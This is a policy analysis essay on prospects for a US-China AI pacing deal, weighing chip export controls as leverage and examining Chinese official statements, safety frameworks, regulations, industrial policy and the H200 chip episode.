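In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to use the threat of throttling China's progress to get a mutual deal, or, as their subtitle puts it, to "trade throttling for pacing".

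Goldstein and Salib (2025) had sounded more conciliatory a year and a half earlier in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, a response to Americans who thought R1 was a reason to race harder. They imagined a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent ten miles away, should run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race.

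They considered the objection that a lead in AI may become more valuable as it grows, if better AI speeds up economic or military growth. They replied that even then, the first steps ahead are worth the least, and a rival at the same level can match them. They proposed a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive, equal control and equal shares of the profits. The laboratory would have to stay at the frontier so that neither government would gain much by racing in secret.

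In 2025 they described the joint laboratory as very different from restricting China's chips. They would now use the threat of throttling to bring China into an agreement, but their view of Beijing is much the same in both essays. They expect it to prefer a draw to a dangerous race, and a dangerous race to certain defeat.

Goldstein and Salib's two arguments conflict in one respect. Throttling gives China more reason to want a deal, but if it works well, the United States gets so close to winning that it has little reason to stop. China could then reasonably doubt that Washington would keep its side of the bargain. Throttling is therefore more useful to their case as a threat than as a settled policy.

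Their advice would change if Beijing signed a deal that left China behind the United States, because Washington could then get limits without offering parity. It would also change if throttling turned out to do China little harm, because China would then have no reason to make concessions in exchange for relief.

### Are chip controls leverage or an obstacle?

These proposals differ on what chip controls are for. Amodei wants them to slow China down, and in November he described his third step as coordinating with China while "holding the line on export controls". Goldstein and Salib would trade restrictions away. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would include China in the coalition and aim the controls mainly at countries outside it. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes extending the American lead to gain time and increase "leverage in international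 negotiations".

A small example shows when leverage could work. Suppose that China values its options like this:

| China's option | Value to China |
|---|---|
| Race with plenty of chips | 7 |
| Race under tight chip controls | 4 |
| Mutual limits, controls lifted | 6 |
| Mutual limits, controls kept | 3 |

In this example, which uses invented payoffs, China prefers racing to mutual limits when there are no controls (7 against 6). With controls in place, it would accept limits if the controls were lifted in return (6 against 4), but refuse if they stayed (3 against 4), because it would be agreeing to remain behind. If China doubts Washington's promise to lift the controls, it would accept limits only if it thought the chance of that happening was greater than one in three. The same controls can therefore produce a deal or prevent one, depending on whether Washington would give them up.

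This kind of leverage can also run out. If China learned to make enough good chips that racing under controls was worth 6.5, it would turn down the deal even if it fully trusted Washington, and the controls give it a reason to reach that point sooner.

The case that controls are an obstacle draws on statements from China. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay proof that America was "pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, said that Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. That describes the essay accurately. But a government eager to make a deal would also denounce the controls, to get more in return for its cooperation, so the complaints are weak evidence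 that China would refuse one.

Bauschard says a large American lead could have a worse result than refusal, because Beijing might think it had little time left to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. A policy meant to increase leverage could then start a war. Nobody knows how large a lead would have that effect, and a race without controls might also alarm Beijing if America were winning.

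China has cooperated with the United States on AI while American controls were in force, so the strongest version of the obstacle argument, that it will not cooperate at all while they last, is wrong. The two governments made their statement on nuclear weapons in 2024, and in September 2026 they took steps, which Amodei welcomed, towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Neither agreement required China to give up much, though, so they don't show that it would accept limits on its best models while the controls last.

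The trade record is also mixed. If Lutnick was right about the magnets, Beijing was willing to bargain for chips. But the later halt to H20 orders suggests that China may value relief from the controls less than Americans assume. Once Washington had agreed to sell the H200, it could no longer offer that chip in return for inspections unless it first threatened to cut off the supply.

On 8 December, China's foreign ministry answered a question about Amodei's latest post by calling for a global framework "based on broad consensus", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). In September the same ministry had warned of fearmongering. The December response was milder, perhaps because Amodei was now talking about a pause that included China, but one press briefing is very weak evidence.

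Of the approaches compared here, Amodei's gets the least bargaining power from chip controls. He would keep them during negotiations and has not offered to lift them in return for limits, so for China his plan resembles the last row of the table. The controls may still gain time, his main reason for wanting them, without China's consent. But they make his third step harder. He could reduce this conflict by naming the conditions under which he would support lifting some of them.

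Neither side's view has been tested, because Washington has not publicly offered China advanced chips in exchange for a limit on frontier AI that inspectors could check. Washington could start with a small offer, such as a fixed number of chips for a data centre open to inspectors from both countries. If Beijing bargained over the terms, the export controls would have proved useful as leverage. If it refused to discuss inspection at all, lifting the controls would probably not bring a deal closer.

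## What Chinese officials and official documents say about AI risk

The United States has never publicly offered China chips in exchange for inspections, so outsiders must judge what China would accept largely from what its officials say. Those statements vary enough that people with firm views can usually find a quotation to support them. Within six days in September 2026, one Chinese ministry accused the United States of seeking technological hegemony, another dismissed American warnings about AI as fearmongering, and Chinese regulators listed loss of control as a core risk.

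### How much weight a statement can bear

A statement carries more authority when its source ranks higher. A decision of the Communist Party's Central Committee binds every ministry, and officials at all levels treat Xi's speeches as guidance. Premier Li Qiang and Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang sit on the Politburo Standing Committee, so their speeches probably reflect agreed policy. A minister's signed article has less authority, and a spokesperson's answer at a press briefing has less still. Professors who talk to state newspapers do not commit the government to anything, although editors tend to pick professors whose views suit it.

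The audience matters because a government has more reason to sound responsible at Davos than in instructions to its own officials. But the two audiences overlap, since Chinese state media publish summaries of Politburo meetings and the Party knows that foreigners read them.

Translation can change the emphasis, as it did in Xi's July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In Xinhua's Chinese text, he says that China has always given equal weight to development and *anquan*, a word that covers both safety and security. The official English version, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), says that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which leaves out the balance with development. Elsewhere in the speech, Xi uses *anquan* for AI that people can control and, three sentences later, for the national security that some countries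 put above everyone else's. The Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong*, is also broad. People use it for fires and crowds too, so it can mean a rogue AI or just a technology whose social effects are no longer under control.

Even a well-translated statement by Xi is weak evidence of his intentions unless he gives something up by making it, and speeches by officials who repeat his phrases add little to that evidence.

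### Speeches and plans, 2023 to 2026

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a Beijing forum for countries in his Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The US had tightened its chip export controls the day before. In it, the Chinese government called for AI that always remains under human control and for tests that sort AI systems by risk. It opposed technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, a clear reference to export controls. It also wanted developing countries to have a bigger say in AI governance, and supported discussing an international AI institution at the United Nations.

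In July 2024, at its Third Plenum, which traditionally sets economic policy, the Central Committee promised to set up a system for overseeing AI *anquan*. The promise is a single clause in a long decision on reform. It appears in a passage on public safety, near food and drug safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity. This placement suggests that the leadership saw AI as a hazard the state should regulate, but it doesn't show which hazard they had in mind. In the same decision, the committee listed AI among the strategic industries it wanted to promote.

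Ding took a similar message to Davos in January 2025. He warned against disorderly competition between countries, and said that a driver on a motorway cannot accelerate confidently without being sure that the brakes work. In his comparison, good brakes let the driver go fast, though Western advocates of a slowdown could welcome the mention of brakes. Xi made a similar comparison in July 2026, saying that good rules would let the "fine steed of AI" gallop "with both speed and stability".

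Chhabra quoted Xi's call to "seize the initiative in AI" from a Politburo study session that Xi led in April 2025, but left out what Xi said there about risks. Xi told the Politburo that AI brought risks China had never faced before, and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. He repeated much of this wording in Shanghai fifteen months later, so on this point, at least, he told foreigners much the same thing as he had told the Politburo.

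Wang and Gong (2025), in *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework*, report that Premier Li Qiang used his speech at the World AI Conference in July 2025 to call for a global framework and rules with "broad consensus". He also complained that chips were in short supply and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. He proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which Cao (2025), in *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, describes as part of an effort to make AI development more open and equitable.

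On the same day, the conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Xinhua, the state news agency, published as *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The plan describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind". It recommends risk testing, sharing information about threats and more research on making AI understandable. It also recommends building more computing infrastructure and helping poorer countries to use AI. It does not limit the size or ability of any model.

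A year later, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the organisation's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Its aims include "increasing access to AI technologies and services" (RCC, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established*, 2026). Xi opened the conference the next day, attending in person for the first time (Vaid, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, 2026).

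In his speech Xi asked countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", but gave no deadline or threshold. He was much more specific with developing countries, promising 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. The Chinese government has therefore committed resources to support its message about access to AI, but has so far spent or given up little to support its international message about safety.

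### Loss of control in the safety frameworks

The most detailed official discussion of loss of control is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which Chinese cybersecurity authorities have issued in three editions. The first edition, from September 2024, raised the possibility that AI systems might one day gather resources, copy themselves, become self-aware and try to take control from people. It listed this among the ethical risks, near the end of a long list. It also listed foreign export restrictions, which could cut off China's supply of chips, as an *anquan* risk. A count of the framework's references to "safety" would therefore include some complaints about American policy.

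The framework's second edition, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control a guiding principle and recommended ways for people to cut off an AI system in an emergency. Martin reports that the third edition, released in September 2026, named loss of control as a core risk. That edition also covers AI that controls physical machines.

Over two years, the drafters moved loss of control from a distant possibility to a central concern. But AFP, in the version published by Hürriyet Daily News, reported that Chinese policymakers had focused more on immediate risks such as deepfakes and child safety until September 2026. Both accounts can be true, since officials can write about a danger for years before their superiors give it priority.

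The framework is guidance, not law. Regulators and technical experts wrote it, and they may worry more about loss of control than the Standing Committee does. It is still better evidence of concern than a speech at Davos, because the drafters were advising Chinese developers on specific precautions.

### Six days in September 2026

On 8 September, three American security agencies accused Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. China's commerce ministry replied the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson said distillation was common practice and American companies did it to Chinese models too. The spokesperson called the accusation further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony and computing power monopoly", and threatened countermeasures if Washington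 acted against Chinese firms.

The ministry made the hegemony charge three days before Amodei published his essay calling for pacing, so Stan was wrong to present it as a reply to that call. The charge is evidence of how Beijing reacts to accusations of copying, not of how it reacts to a proposed slowdown.

The ministry's spokesperson also said that the two presidents had agreed to a government dialogue on AI and that China would join constructive, professional discussions on the basis of "equality, mutual benefit and win-win cooperation". In the longer Chinese version of the statement, the spokesperson also says that large AI models are at a stage when new risks keep appearing, and accuses Washington of making AI resources the property of a few companies when they should be open and fairly available to all.

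Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September. The next day, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published his list of six AI risks. The first was the threat to political security, which in practice means a threat to the Party's rule. Syzov reports that Chen was most worried about "hostile forces" using deepfakes, generated text and social media bots for "cognitive warfare". Chen's other risks were AI-assisted hacking; espionage and data leaks; American technology controls and monopolies; automated decisions in "social governance"; and the effects of AI on warfare.

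None of the six items in Martin's summary of the list is an AI system that escapes its operators. Chen did write about catastrophic misuse, warning that AI could find flaws in critical infrastructure and link them into complete attacks. He also wanted China to speed up "a system for preventing and managing AI security risks", according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). Journal articles take time to prepare, so he probably wrote his before he could have read Amodei's essay. If so, his article shows which risks he thought worth warning Chinese officials about, independently of the essay.

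On 14 September a journalist asked the foreign ministry about the essay. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that fear-mongering and confrontation would only get in the way of global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He added that all parties should promote the "open and inclusive development of AI". The same day, Chinese regulators released the edition of the framework that names loss of control as a core risk.

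In the parts of his reply that Xinhua quotes, Guo complains about confrontation and doesn't say whether China would slow down. Several newspapers still treated the reply as a refusal, as in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). Guo was also responding to a company executive, whose view Trump rejected. *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) notes that on the same Monday, Trump called the push for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy". Guo therefore had no US government offer to accept or reject.

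The Party newspaper Global Times has printed both suspicion of Amodei's motives and concern about AI. In its article *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University says Amodei wants to protect his company from cheaper Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on AI in robots at a Shenzhen institute and once worked with Amodei, says companies gain policy influence and higher valuations by making AI sound more dangerous than it is. But Liu also warns that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

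### The answer to a pause that included China

Amodei's December post was easier for Beijing to respond to, because he now supported a verifiable global pause if China joined it. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told reporters on 8 December that governments had to judge carefully how strictly to regulate AI and act quickly to keep it under control, according to The News International. She also called for a global framework based on broad consensus.

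Almost all of Mao's answer came from Xi's July speech. In the Chinese text, Xi says that the faster AI advances, the more precisely governments must judge how far to regulate it, and the more promptly they must improve their measures against loss of control. The call for a framework with broad consensus is also in his speech, as it was in Li's in 2025. Mao would therefore probably have given the same answer whether or not China was willing to join a pause, so it is weak evidence of what the leadership thought of one.

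### A Chinese academic reading of pause proposals

Chinese academics can discuss a pause in more detail than a spokesperson. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that AI systems might be able to build their own successors within two years, and argued that the world should have the option of a coordinated, verified slowdown. Five researchers at a Fudan University centre for AI governance replied in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026).

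Their main practical objection is that nobody could check compliance. They argue that nuclear weapons programmes need missile silos and other large sites, while a company can train AI secretly in a private data centre, and outsiders can hardly detect a better algorithm. They add that several new generations of models would arrive before diplomats agreed on a treaty, and that thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source developers would remain outside it.

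They also doubt Anthropic's motives. The company filed for a stock market listing three days before it published the report, shortly after investors valued it at $965 billion. Amodei had not signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. Anthropic had reportedly sent six engineers to help America's National Security Agency use one of its models and design cyberattacks.

Anthropic concedes that an AI agreement would be harder to verify than a nuclear one, so the first objection is not just an excuse. The argument about motives is weaker, because a company can profit from a true warning. The researchers also borrow much of this criticism from Americans such as David Sacks and OpenAI's Sam Altman.

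They conclude that "no state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities", which is close to what Amodei wrote about authoritarian countries in January. If officials in Beijing believe Washington won't voluntarily restrict itself, China would race in an assurance game even if it preferred mutual restraint. But the researchers are criticizing promises between companies, which they think will fail unless states enforce them. They hardly discuss what China would do if governments offered to enforce a pause on both sides.

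### Three messages and two readings

Since 2023, Chinese officials have said that AI is risky and must stay under human control. They have also refused terms set by Americans, especially terms meant to keep China behind, and called for equal access to the technology, including chips. All three positions appear in the commerce ministry's statement of 9 September, so a journalist could accurately quote it as a warning, a refusal or an offer.

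Concern about risk is some evidence for belief (b), that China values safety for its own sake. Refusing American terms is evidence against belief (a), that China would accept verifiable restraint, but only for deals that would keep China in second place. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia made that distinction when he told reporters that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, as The News International reported. The demand for access suggests what Beijing might ask for in return for limits, but a government that simply wanted more chips to race with would make the same demand.

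Readers disagree most about whether the expressions of concern are sincere. Some think Chinese leaders really fear AI accidents and misuse. Others think they talk about safety to look like responsible partners and so pressure Washington to loosen its export controls. Some statements fit one interpretation better than the other.

| Statement | Reading that explains it better | Reason |
|---|---|---|
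| Third Plenum decision, 2024 | Sincere concern | The Party was instructing its own officials |
| Xi to the Politburo, April 2025 | Sincere concern | He asked for monitoring and emergency systems at home |
| Safety frameworks, 2024 to 2026 | Mostly sincere concern | They give Chinese developers specific advice, though the first also lists export restrictions as a risk |
| Governance Initiative, 2023, and Li's speech, 2025 | Loosening controls | Both combine safety with complaints about monopolies or scarce chips, for a foreign audience |
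| Ding at Davos, 2025 | Either | He offered a general warning and no commitment |
| Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 | Both | He repeated his domestic language on risk and attacked "overstretching the national security concept" |
| Commerce ministry, 9 September 2026 | Loosening controls | It was defending Chinese companies and attacking American dominance in computing power |
| Chen, 13 September 2026 | Sincere concern, mainly for the Party's rule | He put political security first and did not list rogue AI |
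| Foreign ministry, 14 September 2026 | Neither | Guo offered no help with safety and asked for no chips |
| Foreign ministry, 8 December 2026 | Either | Mao largely repeated Xi |

If Chinese officials talked about AI safety only to get chips, we would expect them to say much less about it at home than abroad. This is mostly not the case, because the Party has issued its own instructions and guidance on AI risk, though the stronger emphasis in the English version of Xi's speech fits the prediction. We would also expect officials to offer cooperation on safety in return for chips, but none do so in the statements in the table. Finally, we would expect them to lose interest in safety once they got chips. Trump agreed to sell China the H200 in December 2025, and nine months later Chinese regulators gave loss of control more prominence than before. This last test is weak, because Washington still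 withheld its best chips and Beijing still had a reason to ask for them.

Even if these officials are sincere, their statements don't establish belief (b), which requires that the leadership would give up something it wants to make a disaster less likely. None of them has said that it would. They present safety as what allows China to develop quickly and steadily. Leaders who were privately willing to slow down might well talk this way, since a government rarely announces a sacrifice before it has to make one, but leaders who would choose speed whenever it conflicted with safety could also talk this way.

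The record best supports the view that Chinese officials are genuinely concerned about some dangers, including hacking and threats to the Party, but are also willing to use safety language to argue against export controls. Officials at the technical level have taken the risk of losing control of AI increasingly seriously. Xi has also mentioned this risk, but too briefly to show how much he would give up to prevent it.

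### Does any text accept foreign inspection?

No Chinese official accepted foreign inspection of Chinese AI laboratories or data centres in any of these speeches and ministry statements. The closest passage in the 2023 initiative calls for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, but it does not specify who would do the reviewing. The same initiative asks countries to respect each other's sovereignty when they supply AI abroad. Under the 2025 action plan's proposal for sharing information about threats, each government could decide what to reveal. The foreign ministry's summary of the agreement that founded the new Shanghai organisation mentions neither inspectors nor limits on members' models.

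None of these officials explicitly ruled out inspection either. A government that expected to negotiate would be unlikely to make such a large concession in advance, and Trump's AI Action Plan contains no offer to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. The officials' silence is therefore only slightly more likely if China would refuse inspection than if it would accept it in return for concessions. A Chinese statement accepting reciprocal checks, even in principle, would be much stronger evidence, especially if it came from Xi or Li, because it would give American negotiators a specific commitment to hold Beijing to.

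## What Chinese law, spending and industrial policy reveal

Laws and budgets are better evidence of a government's intentions than speeches because they require it to give something up. A government that delays a product with a rule gives up some growth, and money it spends on chip factories can't be spent on anything else. Chinese regulators have imposed such rules on AI companies since 2023, mainly to control what chatbots tell the public. They have done much less to limit how powerful a company's models may be.

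### What the binding rules control

China's main AI regulation is the Interim Measures on generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. According to the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the Chinese public must keep the output in line with "socialist core values" and avoid harming social stability. The measures exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so a laboratory could train a dangerous system and use it in-house without breaking them.

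A generative AI service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration. CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025) reports that 346 services had done so by March 2025. By the end of that year, the total had reached 748 and local regulators had registered another 435 applications, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Many of those applications were built on filed models.

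Under the 2024 technical standard for these assessments, testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions. At least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse. The standard lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and invasion of privacy, but not loss of control. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, likewise found that the first national AI security standards dealt with current harms and not frontier risks. A state-led safety benchmark being developed in July 2026 targeted data leaks and hallucinations, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026).

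Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, visibly and in the file's metadata. This rule drove much of the enforcement in 2026, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration penalised two ByteDance apps, Jianying and Jimeng AI, for labelling violations. The regulator reported that it acted against more than 3,500 AI products and removed 960,000 pieces of content in the first phase of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse. These actions show that Chinese officials can make large companies obey.

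The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is the first Chinese cybersecurity statute with an article on AI. Article 20 promises state support for algorithm research and new infrastructure, as the law firm HSF Kramer explains, and calls for better ethical norms and risk monitoring. AI Safety in China concluded that the article adds no new legal requirements. But the amendment raised the maximum fine for cybersecurity violations to 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million, according to Mondaq. A fine of that size is trivial for ByteDance or Alibaba, which have more to fear from a regulator that can take their apps offline.

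Two measures from 2026 regulate more than content. One of them, a regulation on AI companions, bans virtual partners for minors, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. It appears to be the same regulation the University of Cologne describes, which requires providers to undergo a security assessment at launch and again when they reach a million registered users, and to remind anyone who chats for more than two hours to take a break.

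The other measure, a set of joint guidelines on AI agents from May 2026, is more relevant to loss of control. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by their agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a risk, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). But they cover agents in use and do not limit a model's abilities.

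Chinese ethics rules in force since December 2023 cover AI research. Institutions doing ethically sensitive AI work must have a review committee, and outside experts must re-examine projects on highly autonomous systems that could endanger safety or health. But committees that the developers themselves set up still do most of the reviewing.

### How much growth regulators will give up

Chinese regulators have repeatedly softened rules that would have slowed companies down. The first draft of the 2023 measures required all training data to comply with the government's information controls. Regulators dropped that requirement, which would have set Chinese companies back by months, according to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*. TAGAlliances, a network of law firms, thought the final version seemed friendlier to business throughout. Regulators also relaxed several requirements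 in the AI companion rule before finalising it.

Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), a legal scholar, argues that China's AI laws give the public little protection and send companies "a strong pro-growth signal". She warns that this leniency could lead to accidents or even disasters. Later events mostly support her. Caixin Global (2025) reported that the government had shelved its plan for a single comprehensive AI law in favour of a more flexible approach. In autumn 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion requiring victims of generative AI software to show that the provider was at fault (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). But the court also said in its commentary that the more autonomous a system is, the greater the duty of care on its developers and providers relative to its users.

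The training-data episode is the most revealing, because the Party cares about few things more than political control of information. If it gave up some of that control to spare its companies a few months' delay, it would need a strong reason to impose a safety limit that delayed them as long. An accident or a foreign offer might provide one. The evidence is against belief (b), that China values safety for its own sake, at least as of 2023.

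China may adopt stricter rules. In November 2026 officials described planned standards that would cover AI from development to deployment but gave no timetable, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). A binding requirement that companies test models for dangerous capabilities before using them internally would be a much more demanding commitment than anything in force now.

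The registry and the takedowns are also relevant to belief (a), that China would accept verifiable restraint. A government that can make 748 services register could probably enforce a cap on training runs at its own laboratories, which makes it less likely that Beijing would sign a deal and then be unable to keep it. But Chinese officials, or assessors working under Chinese rules, carry out all of these checks, so they don't show whether Beijing would let foreigners do the same.

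### An export rule based on a model's size

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries published a draft that would restrict exports of AI models with at least 2 trillion parameters, or with certain world-leading capabilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). The draft would also ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI "under human control", and gave the example of systems that write and modify malicious software by themselves.

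The draft would limit who can get a model, but not what a company may build. It also has large exceptions: foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, open-source exporters would get simplified licences, and anything already public would be exempt, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Lian Jye Su of Omdia sees the draft as a response to Western restrictions. Most of it is also consistent with a government that only wants to keep its best technology from rivals.

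Still, the size threshold could be useful to negotiators. Companies would have to determine whether a model exceeded it before sending the model abroad, and officials would learn to judge their claims. Officials would need the same skills to enforce a treaty limiting frontier models. The strongest test of Beijing's motives will be whether it stops Chinese companies from publishing their most capable weights, because doing so would mean losing some benefits. The Jamestown Foundation says open-weight models help spread Chinese technical standards in poorer countries and support the domestic chip industry, and it thinks Beijing may introduce tiered rules for them.

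### AI Plus and the money behind it

The State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025 measures success by how widely AI is used. Its targets are for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, in fields from factories and science to public services. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 continues this policy. In its October 2025 proposals for the plan, the Party's Central Committee also called for "extraordinary measures" to make breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies.

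The Chinese state has put more money into chips than into AI itself. The third phase of the national chip fund, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion). A national AI fund set up in January 2025 has 60 billion yuan (about $8.2 billion). Western allies refuse to sell China the machines that print the most advanced chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a state-backed team in Shenzhen had built a prototype of one, and that the government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028.

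American companies spend far more on AI than Chinese companies do. Stanford's AI Index put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, though these figures leave out most Chinese state funding. In February 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) for AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, while Amazon planned to spend about $100 billion in 2025 alone.

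Computing power is a better measure of the race, because money buys less of it in a country under export controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad:

| American policy | US advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows quickly |
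|---|---|---|---|
| Deals that let Chinese firms use American chips remotely | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls on chips, smuggling and remote access | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium expects an outcome between these two scenarios, but in both, China's position in 2030 depends heavily on its own chip factories. Under strict controls, successful domestic production would reduce the American advantage from 17 times to 5 times, which helps explain why Beijing invests so much in chips.

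A small number of chips can mean that China does not want to race or that it cannot. Shortages also force Chinese companies to choose between serving users and training new models, since, as Tech Policy Press points out, they struggle to do both at once. A government intent on reaching superintelligence first would probably reserve chips for training, but AI Plus pushes companies to use more of them to serve customers.

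### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Ó hÉigeartaigh's answer is no, and the AI Plus targets are among the best evidence for it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives a reason Beijing might prefer this policy even if it wanted to surpass the United States. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that past industrial revolutions favoured the countries that spread a new technology most widely through their economies, which were not always the countries that invented it. On this view, China is competing hard to make its economy more productive.

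William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) disagree. In *Wuhan's AI Development*, written with two colleagues in 2025, they describe a state-backed effort to put AI throughout the city of Wuhan so that it can learn from the physical world and from how people behave. They see this as an alternative path to AGI. If they are right, the spread of AI through the economy is part of the race, and anyone counting only giant training runs would miss it. Chinese leaders have also shown interest in AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development and risks of general-purpose AI, using a Chinese term that can also mean AGI.

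Some Chinese companies say outright that they are racing. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's aim is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that its eventual goal was superintelligence. After Anthropic's Mythos raised fears of AI-driven cyberattacks, Chinese firms set out to build their own versions, AsiaOne reports. These firms depend on the state for chips, energy and permission to operate. An essay in Lawfare argues that this dependence pushes them to follow the government's priorities, and that tighter American controls make them more dependent. Beijing could therefore probably turn their separate efforts into a national project quickly if it chose to.

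The evidence suggests that Chinese companies are trying to reach the frontier of AI, while the state mainly wants AI to be used widely and built on Chinese chips. So far the state has no visible programme of its own to reach the frontier. It could have a secret one, but that would need a great many chips, and China has few to spare.

A government focused on AI Plus would give up relatively little by accepting a limit on the largest training runs, provided that its factories and hospitals could keep using existing models. In the payoff table, it would have a lower T, the value of racing while the other side holds back, than a government chasing superintelligence. But it might also see less reason to negotiate about a danger it considers remote.

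### The chips China would not let in

When Trump offered to sell China H200 chips, Chinese companies wanted to buy them, but Beijing held the companies back. Its response helps distinguish limits China chose from limits caused by a shortage of chips.

In July 2026 Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of Nvidia H200 chips. *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that each company had to specify how many chips it wanted and why, and that the total might be below 200,000. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reports that this was less than half of what the companies had requested. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" but still aimed for self-sufficiency.

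ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips in August. James (2026) explains in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing issued import licences case by case, and that most of each company's American-approved allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Many went to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. In *600,000 Nvidia H200 chips stranded in Hong Kong*, Mark (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 were there by November. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw about 420 megawatts. The Russian technology site CNews (2026) also blames the stockpile on Beijing's refusal to let the chips into the mainland.

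A government that thought it was near the end of a race to superintelligence would be unlikely to leave 600,000 good chips in storage, so the episode is fairly strong evidence that Beijing did not see AI that way in 2026. It also shows that Chinese leaders will accept slower AI development to get something they value more, in this case a protected market for Huawei and other domestic chipmakers and less exposure to American pressure. They did not do it for safety, so the episode does not support belief (b).

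Offering to lift chip controls may give American negotiators less leverage than it did in the earlier example. There, mutual limits were worth 6 to China if Washington lifted the controls and 3 if it kept them, while racing under tight controls was worth 4. If Beijing would let in only a fraction of the chips on offer, the 6 might fall to 3.5, and China would turn down the deal because racing was worth 4. Washington could also cut off the chips again the next year, which makes them a poor reward for a lasting commitment. Chinese leaders might instead ask for chip-making equipment, which would keep working after a quarrel but is what Washington is least willing to sell.

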